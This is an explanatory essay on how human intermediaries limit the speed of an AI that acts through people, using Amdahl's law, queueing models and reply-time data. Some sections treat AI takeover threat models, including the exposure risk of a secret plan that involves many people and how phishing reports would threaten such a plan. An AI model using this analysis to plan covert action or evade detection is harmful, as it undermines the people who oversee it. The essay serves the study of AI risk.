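# Human intermediaries as a limit on the speed of an AI that acts through people

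## Why an AI that acts through people is tied to their pace

An artificial intelligence (AI) can read, write and plan many times faster than a person, but it has no hands of its own and cannot sign a permit or cast a vote. For plans that require such things, it must act through intermediaries, who may be workers it hires, allies it recruits or officials it persuades. Intermediaries read messages, think them over and act at human speed, so they may limit how quickly the AI can carry out a plan. The size of that limit matters to people who study the dangers of advanced AI, because a slow plan leaves others more time to notice it. It also matters to people who hope for rapid progress in medicine and science, since much of that work depends on people in laboratories and agencies.

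### One errand, from request to result

Suppose an AI is furnishing an office for its owner and finds a second-hand desk in a shop across town. The desk has to fit through a door 80 centimetres wide, but the listing gives no measurements. The AI posts a small paid job online for someone to go to the shop, measure the desk and send back the figures.

A worker's phone buzzes while she is at lunch, and she looks at it forty minutes later. She works out whether the fee covers her bus fare and wonders whether the request is a scam. She then replies that she is willing, but asks whether the desk's legs come off and whether that counts. The AI answers at once. She reads the answer five minutes later, agrees, and sets out. When the measurements arrive, the AI sees that the desk will fit with its legs removed and starts considering whether to buy it.

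The table compares this errand with the same errand run by a human office manager. The durations are invented, to show the arithmetic.

| Step | A person asks | An AI thinking 100 times faster asks |
|---|---|---|
| Asker writes the request | 5 min | 3 s |
| Worker notices it | 40 min | 40 min |
| Worker decides and replies with a question | 10 min | 10 min |
| Asker answers the question | 5 min | 3 s |
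| Worker reads the answer and agrees | 5 min | 5 min |
| Worker travels to the shop | 25 min | 25 min |
| Worker measures the desk | 10 min | 10 min |
| Worker reports back | 5 min | 5 min |
| Asker decides what to do next | 10 min | 6 s |
| Total | 115 min | 95 min 12 s |

If the AI thinks a hundred times faster, the task takes about 17 per cent less time. Thinking ten thousand times faster than it did originally saves only another twelve seconds, and any further increase saves almost nothing. Computer engineers calculate this limit with a standard formula, Amdahl's law.

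The AI could have saved more time than the table suggests. If its first message had mentioned the legs, the worker would not have had to ask her question. Choosing a worker who was already on the shop's street would have removed most of the journey. The AI could also have phoned the shop and asked an assistant to hold up a tape measure, although the assistant is an intermediary too and may be busy with a customer. These changes save time by removing or shortening human steps, but the worker still reads, walks and measures at her own speed.

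### The terms

Response latency is the time between a request reaching a person and that person's first answer. Here it is fifty minutes, most of which the person spends at lunch. Action time is how long the person takes to carry out the task after agreeing to it, here forty minutes of travelling, measuring and reporting. The two depend on different things, so a higher fee might get the person to agree sooner but would do little to shorten the bus journey.

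A round is one exchange in which the AI asks, waits for an answer or a result, and then chooses its next step. The errand took two rounds because the worker had a question. The extra round added little time only because she still had the phone in her hand. If she had put it away, the AI's instant reply could have gone unread for another forty minutes.

Coordination delay is the extra waiting caused by several people having to agree, meet or act in order. A group may be slow even if each person in it is prompt, for example when the shop's two partners must both approve a discount, or when the desk needs a driver and a porter at the same hour.

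The speed multiplier is the number of times faster than a person the AI does the thinking in a plan; in the table it is 100. Throughput is how much work gets done per day. An AI can hold many conversations at once, so it could post two hundred such jobs and have two hundred desks measured by evening. Its throughput would then be enormous, and the wait for any particular desk would still be about an hour and a half. (Offering the *same* job to twenty people and taking the first who accepts is another matter, since that can shorten the wait itself.)

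The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another, and it sets the shortest possible duration of a plan. The AI should have the measurements before it buys the desk, and it must buy the desk before it sends a van. Somebody can paint the office in the meantime, but if the painting finishes before the desk arrives, a faster painter would not shorten the plan. Whether an intermediary delays a plan therefore depends on whether their task is on the critical path, as well as on how long it takes.

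### What a worker, an ally and an official must each decide

The worker's decision was easy. She had to judge whether the pay was fair, whether she could do the job, and whether the request was honest and safe. She did not need to know why anyone wanted the desk, and another worker could have taken her place if she had refused.

An ally helps because they share the AI's aim or expect to gain if it succeeds. They have to judge the AI itself and whether it will keep its promises. This trust usually grows over several rounds of contact, with time between them for the ally to reflect or ask a friend. Allies are also harder to replace than workers, because if one drops out after a month of conversation, the AI loses that month's progress.

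An official's authority belongs to the office, so the official has to check whether the rules permit an act and who else must sign. Much of the resulting wait is coordination delay, which can be long even when everyone involved works quickly. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes from 2014, remarks that companies and governments move slowly relative to the people in them. In its example, an employee of a large shop can respond at once to the theft of chewing gum, but only because the company worked out its procedures beforehand, perhaps over months or years. A request can therefore go through quickly if it fits an existing procedure, but otherwise has to wait while the organisation works out how to handle it.

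Any human intermediary also slows an AI down because people take in and work out far more than they can put into words. *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016), part of a discussion of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence, describes this as a very high ratio of computing to communicating, which leaves a backlog of conclusions inside each person's head. Computers can pass on their results about as fast as they reach them. The piece also claims that brains out-compute machines, an estimate from 2016, but the limit on communication does not depend on that claim. The worker in the shop sees that the desk is scratched, that a better one stands beside it and that the owner seems keen to sell, but she sends only two numbers. To get the rest, the AI has to ask, which takes another round of messages.

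### From the falling teacup to the sluggish actuator

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) illustrates the mismatch with a whole brain emulation, a detailed software copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. The blogger Milan reproduces the passage in *On the potential of superfast minds*. At ten thousand times the speed of a biological brain, the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The outside world would seem to move in slow motion. If a human friend dropped a teacup, the emulation would watch it fall for what felt like several hours, and could order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap before the friend's face fully showed a reaction.

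A cup dropped from one metre lands in about 0.45 seconds. To a mind running at ten thousand times human speed, that would feel like an hour and a quarter, so "hours" is a slight exaggeration. The replacement cup matters more. The fast mind can order it while the old cup is still falling, but if people pack and deliver it, they work at the friend's pace. The errand worker's fifty-minute silence would feel like almost a year to that mind.

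An AI that thinks much faster than the world around it moves has reason to avoid waiting for that world where it can. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom expected such an AI to cope partly by being very tiny or virtual, so that more of what it dealt with would happen at its own speed. An AI can already do much valuable work, such as writing a program or checking a proof, without waiting for anybody. Human intermediaries limit its speed only when a plan extends beyond the computer and needs someone's physical help, consent or signature.

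Anders Sandberg, a long-time colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, described the mismatch in engineering terms in a paper on time compression, *There Is Plenty of Time at the Bottom*. He considers a system with a fast controller, the part that makes decisions, and slow actuators, the parts that carry them out. A household thermostat that reads the temperature a thousand times a second warms the room no sooner than one that reads it every minute, because the radiator limits how fast the room warms. An AI that works through people is similarly limited by how fast they act.

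Sandberg also writes about gaps in speed between computation and human control, where the human supervisor is slower. Human slowness delays an AI that needs people to act for it, but it also delays the people who would have to notice that something was wrong, agree on what it was and intervene. If relying on intermediaries makes a plan take three weeks, the delay gives little protection when the responsible agency needs four weeks to respond.

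### Amodei's limits on what intelligence can speed up

The figure of ten thousand is hypothetical, chosen for a thought experiment. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, used a speed multiplier of roughly 10 to 100 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on what advanced AI could achieve if all goes well. He based the range on systems of that time, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps twenty. Larger models tend to be slower and better chips tend to make them faster, and he judged that the two effects had so far roughly cancelled out. The range therefore describes the speed of reading and writing, not how fast a whole plan would go. Amodei adds that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may hold the AI back.

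Amodei's "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, runs as millions of copies, and can do anything a person working remotely can, including give people directions. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. In biology, he imagines it telling people which experiments to run, as a senior scientist tells graduate students. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his later essay on the risks, repeats this definition, so the AI he worries about has the same speed and lack of a body as the one he hopes will cure diseases.

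Amodei then asks what becomes scarce once intelligence is plentiful. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and in the same way a project may gain little from more thinking. He lists five factors:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, hardware takes time, and so does "anything involving communicating with people". Experiments often have to follow one another, each building on the last, so a large project may have a minimum duration that no further intelligence reduces.
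- The need for data, as in particle physics, where accelerators supply too little for physicists to choose between theories.
- Intrinsic complexity. Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can now.
- Constraints from humans, such as legal requirements on clinical trials, the behaviour of governments, and people's reluctance to change their habits.
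- Physical laws, such as the speed of light.

The errand worker falls under the first factor. Officials and many allies fall under both the first and the fourth, because rules and reluctance add to the time a conversation takes. Amodei's fourth factor partly reflects good behaviour, because an AI whose aims match those of the people it serves would not want to break laws or harm anyone to save time. An AI without such scruples would lack that restraint, but it would still wait just as long for a reply from a minister's office.

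Amodei expects the other factors on the list to limit intelligence heavily at first, but he expects intelligence to find ways around them over time, for example through laboratory methods that replace animal experiments or a better system of clinical trials. He therefore guesses that defeating most diseases, along with much else, might take 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) offers an explanation for why this would take years and not months. The paper accepts that AI could speed up routine scientific work tenfold by running assays and screening compounds in parallel. But each breakthrough depends on understanding the one before, and extra workers do not remove that dependence. In the paper's model, the best team gets smaller as AI improves, because the effort of coordinating another thinker comes to exceed what that thinker adds. This argument about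 discovery applies only partly to errands. Two hundred workers can measure two hundred desks at once, but if each request depends on the last reply, the replies have to come in order.

Designers of ordinary AI systems face a mild version of the same problem when they require human approval or advice. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025), which argues for systems that pair AI with people, addresses the objection of "the human as a bottleneck". It accepts the objection for some urgent work, but argues that for many complex tasks a slight delay is worthwhile if human input makes success much more likely. It adds that a system can do most subtasks alone and call on people only at critical points, and it expects the best amount of human involvement to fall as AI improves. Designers can have a system consult a reviewer less often, but the woman with the tape measure is harder to remove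 because the AI needs her, or a robot or camera in her place, to find out how wide the desk is.

People disagree about how much protection this gives. Some think that working at human pace gives society time to notice a dangerous plan and respond. *A critique of AI takeover scenarios* adds that people hired online could not build an advanced factory from scratch in a few months, however capable the AI directing them. Others think money, numbers and automation would remove most of the delay. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a forum discussion of Amodei's essay, one commenter doubts that anyone can be confident such bottlenecks are unavoidable, and another expects experiments to run at least ten times faster with human-like robots than through people.

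## Models of serial steps, waiting times and groups

### The ceiling on speed-up

The desk errand took two rounds and less than two hours, but the same arithmetic applies to plans that take weeks. Suppose a plan contains human steps that take H days and thinking that would take a human C days, and each step has to wait for the one before. An AI that thinks s times as fast as a human finishes the thinking in C/s days, so the whole plan takes H + C/s days.

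If a plan has ten rounds, and in each round the planner thinks for two days and then waits one day for someone's answer, C is 20 days and H is 10 days.

| Speed multiplier | Days thinking | Days waiting | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a person) | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 10 | 10.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 10 | 10.02 |

The first tenfold increase in speed saves 18 days, the next saves 1.8 days, and the one after that saves about four hours. The plan never takes less than ten days, however fast the AI thinks.

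The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about adding processors to a computer. If a part that took a fraction f of the original time becomes s times faster, the whole job runs 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times faster, which can never exceed 1/(1 − f). Thinking takes two thirds of the time in the ten-round plan, so the plan can run at most three times faster. The limit is much lower in an example from *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies the law to chip design. If AI speeds up a fifth of the job twentyfold, the whole job runs only 1.235 times faster, and an infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 1.25. Real work does not all happen in sequence, as the paper notes, so H should count only the human steps on the critical path.

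Human steps can get faster too. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) extends Amdahl's law to jobs in which every stage has its own speed-up. The total time is the sum of each stage's original time divided by its speed-up. If the AI thinks 100 times faster and people answer twice as fast, the ten-round plan takes 5.2 days. With the AI already thinking 100 times faster, halving the wait for people saves five days, while a further tenfold speed-up in thinking would save four hours.

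Halving the number of rounds saves about as much, and an AI can sometimes do that by thinking more. The plan has ten rounds because the planner needs each answer before choosing the next question. A planner who works out beforehand what to do after either answer can put two questions into one message. Suppose this cuts the rounds to five but multiplies the thinking by ten, to 200 days at human speed. A human planner would never do it, since the plan would then take 205 days instead of 30. An AI with a speed multiplier of 100 would finish in seven days instead of 10.2. Ten yes-or-no answers can come in 1,024 combinations, however, and although a fast AI might prepare instructions for all of them, the time the worker needs to read them limits how far this can go.

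A faster AI can also run more plans at once. *The Novelty Bottleneck* connects this use of extra capacity with Gustafson's law, a 1988 counterpoint to Amdahl's law. Running more plans raises throughput but does not shorten the ten days.

### How a priority list produces very long waits

The discussion so far has assumed that every answer takes exactly a day. Real waits vary, and the more rounds a plan has, the more likely it is to include a long wait.

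The simplest assumption is that a person is equally likely to answer in any given minute, however long the request has already waited. This is called a Poisson process, and the waits are exponentially distributed. If the average wait is 24 hours, about 5 per cent of waits last more than three days and fewer than one in a thousand last more than a week.

E-mail reply times seem to be heavy-tailed, meaning that most waits are short but a few are so long that they dominate the average. *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* (Barabási, 2005) used a university's e-mail records and found that the chance of a user taking a time τ to reply fell roughly in proportion to 1/τ. Under that rule, as many replies take between ten and a hundred hours as take between one and ten.

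Barabási explained the pattern with a simple model of a to-do list:

1. A person keeps a list of fixed length, and each task on it has a priority, which is a random number.
2. At each step she does the task with the highest priority. Occasionally she picks a task at random instead.
3. The finished task leaves the list, and a new task with a new random priority takes its place.

The list soon fills with unimportant leftovers. A new task usually outranks them, so she does it at once. Occasionally a new task matters even less than the leftovers, and it may sit on the list for a very long time. This happens even when the list holds only two tasks.

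*Exact results for the Barabási model of human dynamics* (Vázquez) solves the two-task case exactly. Its formula implies that a person who follows her priorities in 99 steps out of 100, and picks at random in the other, does 97 per cent of new tasks immediately. The other 3 per cent wait about 39 steps on average. The average over all tasks is two steps, the same as the length of the list, because each step adds one step of waiting for each of the two tasks on the list and one task leaves. *A Generalization of Barabási Priority Model of Human Dynamics* (Komjáthy, Simon and Vágó, 2012) proves that the average equals the length of the list for longer lists too, provided some choices are random.

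Setting priorities does not change the average wait, but it shifts the waiting from important requests to unimportant ones. How long an AI waits for a busy person therefore depends heavily on how that person ranks its request. An office that handles applications in order of arrival does not produce the small share of very long waits that priorities do. According to Barabási, most tasks then wait about equally long, so the wait can be predictable even when the office is slow.

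Barabási fixed the length of the list because people can hold only so many tasks in mind. Vázquez, Oliveira and colleagues, in *Modeling bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, also studied a list that can grow without limit, like a pile of letters on a desk. If letters arrive at least as fast as the person answers them, the chance of a wait of length τ falls as 1/τ^(3/2) instead of 1/τ. The exponent of 3/2 comes from the way the pile's height changes. When letters arrive exactly as fast as the person answers them, the height drifts up and down at random, and an unimportant letter may have to wait until the pile is cleared.

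If she handles letters faster than they arrive, waits beyond a certain length become rare. That length depends strongly on how busy she is. If she can handle ten letters a day, it is a little over one day when five arrive daily and about 38 days when nine do, by the formula that Vázquez and colleagues give.

If a person receives more letters than she can handle, some never get an answer. Darwin answered 32 per cent of his letters, Freud 31 per cent and Einstein 24 per cent. The reply times of all three fitted a power law with an exponent of 3/2, while the timing of e-mail, web browsing and library loans fitted one with an exponent of 1. An AI that writes to someone this overloaded has to decide when to stop waiting and ask another person.

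### Priorities, or nights and weekends?

In *Comment on The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, Stouffer, Malmgren and Amaral (2005) reanalysed the same e-mails and found that a log-normal curve fitted the waits better than Barabási's. The logarithms of the waits in a log-normal curve form a bell shape, so there is a typical wait. The result held for the reply times of 760 users who had answered at least ten messages. They also objected that, when people almost always follow their priorities, Barabási's model predicts that 99.9 per cent of tasks are done as soon as they arrive.

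Barabási, Goh and Vazquez (2005), in *Reply to Comment on "The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics"*, answered that the two curves share the same leading term, 1/τ, and that the records were too short to tell them apart. They also found many immediate replies when they measured the delay from the time the recipient next sent an e-mail, instead of from the message's arrival. This supports the model, but the sender's wait still includes the hours before the recipient looks at the screen.

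A simpler cause of long gaps is that people sleep and take weekends off. Malmgren, Stouffer and colleagues (2009), in *A Poissonian explanation for heavy tails in e-mail communication*, built a model in which people start e-mail sessions at rates that vary with the time of day and the day of the week, then tend to send several messages in a row. Across 394 accounts, a statistical test rejected a power law with exponent 1 for 344 accounts and the new model for one. Malmgren, Stouffer and colleagues (2009), in *On universality in human correspondence activity*, then fitted a similar model to the letters of 16 writers, performers, politicians and scientists. Much of the heavy tail in these letters came from changes over a lifetime, such as a fifty-fold rise in the rate at which Einstein sent letters. However, both studies measured the time between messages a person sent, not how long anyone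 waited for a reply.

In *Circadian pattern and burstiness in mobile phone communication* (2011), Jo, Karsai and colleagues tested the rhythm explanation on the calls of 5.2 million people over 119 days. They stretched the clock at busy hours and compressed it at quiet ones, which removed the daily and weekly cycles. The heavy tails remained. On a scale where 0 means purely random timing and 1 means extreme bursts, the most active caller's score fell from 0.47 to 0.25. Rhythms evidently explain only part of the pattern. The remainder does not prove Barabási right, because the habit of making several calls in a row would also survive the adjustment. *Toward Temporal Realism in City-Scale Crisis Response Simulation using LLM Agents* (2026) describes the main families of explanation as complementary.

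The cause of the wait determines what would shorten it. If people are slow to reply because they are asleep, a request to someone in another time zone gets a faster answer. If they are busy with more important things, only a less busy person or a more important request will help.

### Asking several people at once

An AI that needs an answer from any one of several people can ask them all and act on the first reply. Suppose ten people's response times are independent and exponentially distributed, with a mean of 24 hours. The first answer then arrives after 2.4 hours on average, a tenth of the average wait for a single person. If the AI needs all ten answers, it waits an average of 2.4 hours for the first, 24/9 hours more for the second because nine people remain, 24/8 hours more for the third, and so on up to 24 hours more for the last, which totals about 70 hours.

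In the ten-round plan, an AI with a speed multiplier of 100 needs 10.2 days when it asks one person per round. If an answer from any one of ten people is enough in each round, it needs 1.2 days. If every round requires answers from all ten, it needs 29.5 days. A human planner who consulted one person per round would need 30 days, so waiting for all ten answers removes nearly all the advantage of thinking a hundred times faster.

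The contrast is sharper when waiting times have heavy tails. In a Pareto distribution, the standard power law, every wait lasts at least some minimum m. With a density exponent of 3/2, the chance of waiting longer than t is √(m/t). Half the waits end within 4m, yet the average is infinite. The running average keeps growing as more waits are included, because a single enormous wait can outweigh all the earlier ones. If the AI asks n people, the chance that nobody has answered by time t is (m/t)^(n/2), and the average wait for the first answer is m × n/(n − 2) for n > 2. This average is still infinite with two people, but it is 3m with three.

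| Who must answer | Exponential waits, average | Pareto waits with a one-hour minimum, average | Same Pareto waits, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 24 h | infinite | 4 h |
| First of three | 8 h | 3 h | 1.6 h |
| First of ten | 2.4 h | 1.25 h | 1.15 h |
| All ten | 70 h | infinite | 223 h |

An infinite average wait is an idealisation. It can arise in the model of the overloaded letter-writer, but Vázquez showed that the average is finite in Barabási's model with a fixed list. The medians are a safer guide, and they show a similar pattern. The median wait for the first of ten answers is little more than an hour, while for the last it is more than nine days.

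People who never answer widen the gap further. If each person answers a third of requests, roughly as Darwin did, there is a 1.7 per cent chance that none of ten people answers and about a 1 in 59,000 chance that all ten do.

These calculations fail when one cause delays everybody. If all ten people live in the same town and the message arrives eight hours before they wake, the first answer takes about 10.4 hours instead of 2.4. A public holiday or a manager who tells the whole office to wait would also delay everyone. In the extreme case all ten answer at the same moment, so the first and last answers both take as long as one person's would. Asking more people shortens only the response latency, since the worker who accepts still needs her full action time.

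### What each extra person adds to the risk

If a plan depends on secrecy, each extra person involved adds to the exposure risk, which is the chance that at least one of them reveals the plan. If each of n people does so independently with probability q, the exposure risk is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With q at 1 per cent, it is about 10 per cent for ten people and 63 per cent for a hundred. An AI that is doing something openly, such as buying a desk, can ask ten people and at worst waste their time.

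Asking more people at once saves less and less additional time, while the risk keeps growing. In the exponential example, asking ten people instead of one brings the first answer 21.6 hours sooner and adds just under nine percentage points of risk. Asking a hundred instead of ten saves only about two more hours and adds 54 points. The risk also builds over the rounds. If the AI approaches ten new people in each round of the 1.2-day version of the ten-round plan, it involves a hundred people, and the plan is more likely than not to become known.

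The 1 per cent figure is an assumption, and only evidence about actual leaks could replace it. Independence is doubtful here too, because one worried person may alert the others or a close-knit group may keep quiet together. Someone who says nothing in the first week may still speak in the second, so a slow plan with few people can be as risky as a quick one with many.

### Tasks that people must do together

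A meeting is harder to arrange than ten separate replies, because everyone has to be free at the same time. *Impact of interactions on human dynamics* (Oliveira and Vazquez, 2007) models this problem for two people. Each has a priority list containing some private tasks and one shared task, and they do the shared task only if both rank it highest at the same step.

Suppose two people each have five private tasks with random priorities between 0 and 1, and their meeting has a priority of 0.5 for both. The chance that all five private tasks rank lower than the meeting is 1/32 for one person, but 1/1,024 for both at once. A task that either person would reach alone after about 32 steps therefore takes about a thousand steps when they must do it together. The gaps between meetings have a heavy tail, whose exponent depends only on the busier person's list. The exponent is 2 if each person has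 one private task and falls towards 1 as the longer list grows, which makes very long gaps more common.

With more people, it starts to matter who shares tasks with whom. Min, Goh and Kim (2009) found in *Waiting time dynamics of priority-queue networks* that if every pair of people shares a task that both must choose to do, joint activity gradually stops. One person is waiting for a second, who is waiting for a third, who is waiting for the first. This deadlock does not occur if every shared task goes through one central person, or if either person in a pair can start the task alone, as with a phone call that the other usually picks up.

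Cho, Min and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized priority-queue network dynamics*, found that rank does not eliminate long waits. They modelled a hierarchy in which everyone below a superior must join in whenever the superior chooses the shared task. Most shared tasks are then done at once, but a task that is put off can still wait extremely long, at every level. Subordinates' own tasks are delayed more, because calls from above keep interrupting them. An official whose superior backs a request may deal with it today, while other applications wait longer.

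People may also stop turning up if others fail to. *Absorbing phase transition in a queueing model of coupled adaptive agents* (Vazquez, 2026) models people who each choose how high to rank a shared task. The ranking is R − c(1 − p)/p, where R is the value of the task, c is the penalty for offering in vain, and p is the estimated chance that the partner will take part. With R at 0.9 and c at 0.35, someone who expects her partner to take part half the time ranks the task at 0.55. If her estimate falls to 28 per cent, the ranking drops to zero and she stops offering, and her partner soon notices and stops too.

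Pairs in this model tend either to meet regularly or hardly at all. In 140 simulated runs with identical settings, 45 pairs ended up hardly meeting, and none recovered when left alone. To restart the meetings, one partner had to keep offering without success for about three quarters of the other's memory span. An AI organising people could keep this up more easily than most humans, but the delay would still be on a human timescale.

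Larger groups are more fragile because the meetings can collapse if any one member loses faith. In Vazquez's equations, the largest group that can last has two to five members, depending on how much a member loses when an offer is wasted. If the meeting becomes more valuable as the group grows, the calculated limit rises to between 8 and 13. In the simulations, however, only pairs met reliably, groups of three barely met, and larger groups died out. This suggests that higher pay would do little for a plan that needs many busy people in one room. Vazquez also found that when people can choose whether to take part, heavy tails remain only near the boundary between meeting and not meeting.

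### Brooks's argument about team size

Even a group that does meet spends time keeping its members informed. In 1975 the software engineer Fred Brooks argued that adding people to a late project makes it later, partly because each newcomer has to coordinate with the others. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred. If everyone on a team works eight hours a day and spends half an hour with each colleague, eight people do 36 hours of useful work between them. Sixteen people do only eight hours, the same as one person working alone, and with seventeen people the meetings take up the whole day.

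An AI can avoid much of this coordination by acting as the hub. If ten workers each deal only with the AI, there are ten links instead of 45, and the AI's part of each conversation takes seconds. Min and colleagues found that a similar network, with one person in the middle, did not freeze. This arrangement suits errands, since the person measuring the desk never has to meet the van driver. It suits allies and officials less well, because allies may want to judge one another before they commit, and members of a committee have to argue and vote together.

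### What models can and cannot settle

If each of ten rounds depends on the one before and includes a day of waiting, the plan will take at least ten days, however fast the AI thinks. This minimum follows from arithmetic, so anyone who expects an AI to carry out such a plan in hours must believe that it needs fewer rounds, that people will answer much faster, or that it can do without them. Evidence about people and tasks can test each of these beliefs.

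These models cannot be used to work out how long people actually take to reply. A step on a priority list has no fixed length in hours, and the e-mail dispute showed that different mechanisms can produce almost the same curve of waiting times. Min and colleagues pointed out that nobody had yet used real records to test how a person's place in a network affects waiting. Vazquez's equations allowed for groups of three, but those groups did not survive in his own simulations. None of the models includes a worker who hesitates because the request comes from an AI, or an ally who becomes more willing after thinking for a week. The average of 24 hours is just a convenient figure for calculation, and finding out whether people take twenty minutes or twenty days requires measuring their reply times.

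## Records of how long people take to reply, accept work and finish it

The typical recorded time for a human step ranges from about twenty seconds for clicking a link to about forty days for filling a job.

### Acts that take less than a minute

Some of the fastest responses come from security training, in which companies send their own staff fake phishing e-mails to see who can be tricked into opening a link or giving away a password. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* gives times from exercises in 2023. Among people who clicked the link, the median time between opening the e-mail and clicking was 21 seconds. Those who went on to type in their details took another 28 seconds.

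People can therefore act on a message in under a minute if they only have to click and don't stop to think. But the figure of 21 seconds is measured from when they open the e-mail, so it leaves out any hours the e-mail spent unread, and it describes only the one or two people in a hundred who click. Verizon (2026) found that the median click rate was 40 per cent higher for calls and text messages than for e-mail. Ucar, in *2026 Verizon DBIR*, gives the rates as 2 per cent and 1.4 per cent.

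Far more people reported the message in the 2023 exercises: 20 per cent of all users, and 11 per cent of those who had clicked. If ten people each independently have a 20 per cent chance of reporting a message, the chance that at least one of them will is 89 per cent. A 20 per cent reporting rate is much worse for a secret plan than the 1 per cent per person assumed earlier, although employers run these exercises partly to teach staff to report such messages.

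### Chat and phone messages

Software developers who ask a question in a public chat room often get an answer within minutes. *A First Look at Developers' Live Chat on Gitter* (2021) timed the first response in 173,278 dialogues from eight communities. The average was 220 seconds, 80 per cent of dialogues had a response within 343 seconds, and the most common delay was 23 seconds. A question in a public room reaches many people, so these are waits for whoever answers first, not for a particular person. The longest delay was 21 minutes, which is suspiciously short for so many dialogues and may mean that the method of sorting messages into dialogues missed late answers.

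Conversations with chatbots are closer to the case of an AI waiting for a person, because one side already answers in seconds. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found a median response time of 6 seconds across 4.4 million chatbot replies from April 2023 to July 2025. *ShareChat* (2025) also timed the users. ChatGPT took an average of 18.4 seconds to reply, and users then took an average of 1,580 seconds, or about 26 minutes, to send another message. The user's delay was nearly 99 per cent of the average exchange. Grok users took 931 seconds.

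A few users who came back the next day may account for much of those averages. Users tended to take longer to reply to longer chatbot answers, but answer length explained very little of the variation in waits. In *Worth the Wait?*, users wrote again after 17.6 per cent of the chatbot's first replies and 73.5 per cent of later ones. Someone who already has the answer they wanted has no reason to write again, so their silence is not a refusal. Still, an AI that needed a second message from these users would not have received one in 82 per cent of conversations.

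AI systems also leave messages unanswered. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) compared the first week of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with six Reddit communities about programming and data. The agents answered 9.6 per cent of comments, and half of their answers came within 4.55 seconds. People on Reddit replied much more slowly but answered 36.2 per cent of comments.

Private phone messages are harder to study, because researchers have to ask people to hand over their chats. *Development and evaluation of Dona, a privacy-preserving donation platform for messaging data* (Hakobyan, Hillmann and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than 1,500 chats collected from 85 people. The researchers kept only the times and lengths of the messages, and found the same bursts of activity that others had found in phone records. They usually ask WhatsApp users for only their five to seven most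 important chats, so the data cover close friends better than strangers.

The number of people in a chat seems to affect whether and how quickly they reply. *Applying NLP to iMessages* (2025) studied the message histories of three people, who all replied most often and fastest in one-to-one chats and least often in large groups. *A Study of WhatsApp Usage Patterns and Prediction Models without Message Content* (2018) also found quick replies across 10,730 WhatsApp groups, 71.5 per cent of which had only two members. Replies are fast in the developers' large chat rooms too, but any knowledgeable stranger can answer there. In a group of friends, each person may leave the reply to someone else. An AI that needs an answer from one particular person would probably do better to write to that person alone.

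### E-mail between people who know each other

*Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015) covers two million Yahoo Mail users in 1.3 million pairs whose members had sent each other at least five replies. Half of all replies came within 47 minutes, more than 90 per cent came within a day, and the most common delay was two minutes. The mean was 1,157 minutes, or about 19 hours, with a standard deviation of nearly 14 days. As in Barabási's model of priorities, a few very long waits pull the mean far above the typical wait.

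For a plan with many rounds, the mean is the better guide. Ten waits of 47 minutes would take less than eight hours, but ten waits with a mean of 19 hours take eight days on average. If each reply has a 90 per cent chance of arriving within a day, independently of the others, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of the ten takes longer. The ten-day wait assumed for the ten-round plan was therefore roughly right, at least for e-mail.

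People replied faster on days when they received more e-mail, but to a smaller share of it. They answered about 25 per cent of their messages on days with little e-mail and less than 5 per cent on days with about a hundred messages, when their replies were also shorter. Much of this e-mail was advertising that nobody would answer, but the share also fell when Kooti and colleagues counted only messages from contacts. The researchers suggest that people with a lot of e-mail check it often and answer whatever has just arrived. If so, newer messages have probably pushed an unanswered one down the list, and waiting another week may do little good.

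Replies also became faster as a thread went on, except for the last one, which was much slower. Longer threads had shorter waits throughout, perhaps partly because people who reply quickly write more messages before they lose interest. The pattern therefore does not prove that adding more exchanges makes people reply faster.

In The Brink's *Looking for Jobs on Indeed or LinkedIn?*, an interview from Boston University, the economist Andrey Fradkin, who used to work at Airbnb, says that in the site's early days guests and hosts had to exchange many messages before they could agree on a booking, whereas guests could book a hotel room without writing to anyone. The conversations broke down easily, and people who had been through this were much less likely to use the site again.

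Some of the differences in the Yahoo data suggest what shortens a wait:

- Replies from phones had a median delay of 28 minutes, against 62 minutes for desktop computers.
- Messages with attachments waited a median of 56 minutes, against 32 minutes for those without.
- Teenagers took 13 minutes and people over 50 took 47.
- Messages that arrived at night or at the weekend waited longer.

Kooti and colleagues had a computer predict whether a reply would take less than 15 minutes, more than 164 minutes, or something in between. It used 83 facts about each exchange, not including what the message said, and the best single predictor was how quickly the same person had replied before. Its predictions were right less than 60% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for always guessing the same answer. An AI could use such records to choose people who reply quickly, but it would still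 often be wrong about how long a particular reply would take.

### Freelance and gig work

On freelance sites, people offer to work within minutes, but the finished work takes far longer. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses records of about 61,000 coding jobs, with budgets of $30 to $250, and 2.7 million applications from Freelancer.com, a large online marketplace for short jobs. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the median application arrived 8.8 minutes after the job was posted, and the mean was 210 minutes. These figures cover all applications, so the first one usually arrives sooner. The jobs typically take a few hours or days, and a one-day job lasts about 160 times as long as the median wait for an application.

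Applicants decide quickly because applying commits them to very little. In the most recent data, the median time between opening a job description and sending an application was 26 seconds, down from 42 seconds before ChatGPT's release. These figures exclude applications that took less than four seconds or more than twelve minutes. Freelancer.com introduced an AI tool that writes an application at the click of a button, and 14 per cent of the applications after ChatGPT's release came through it.

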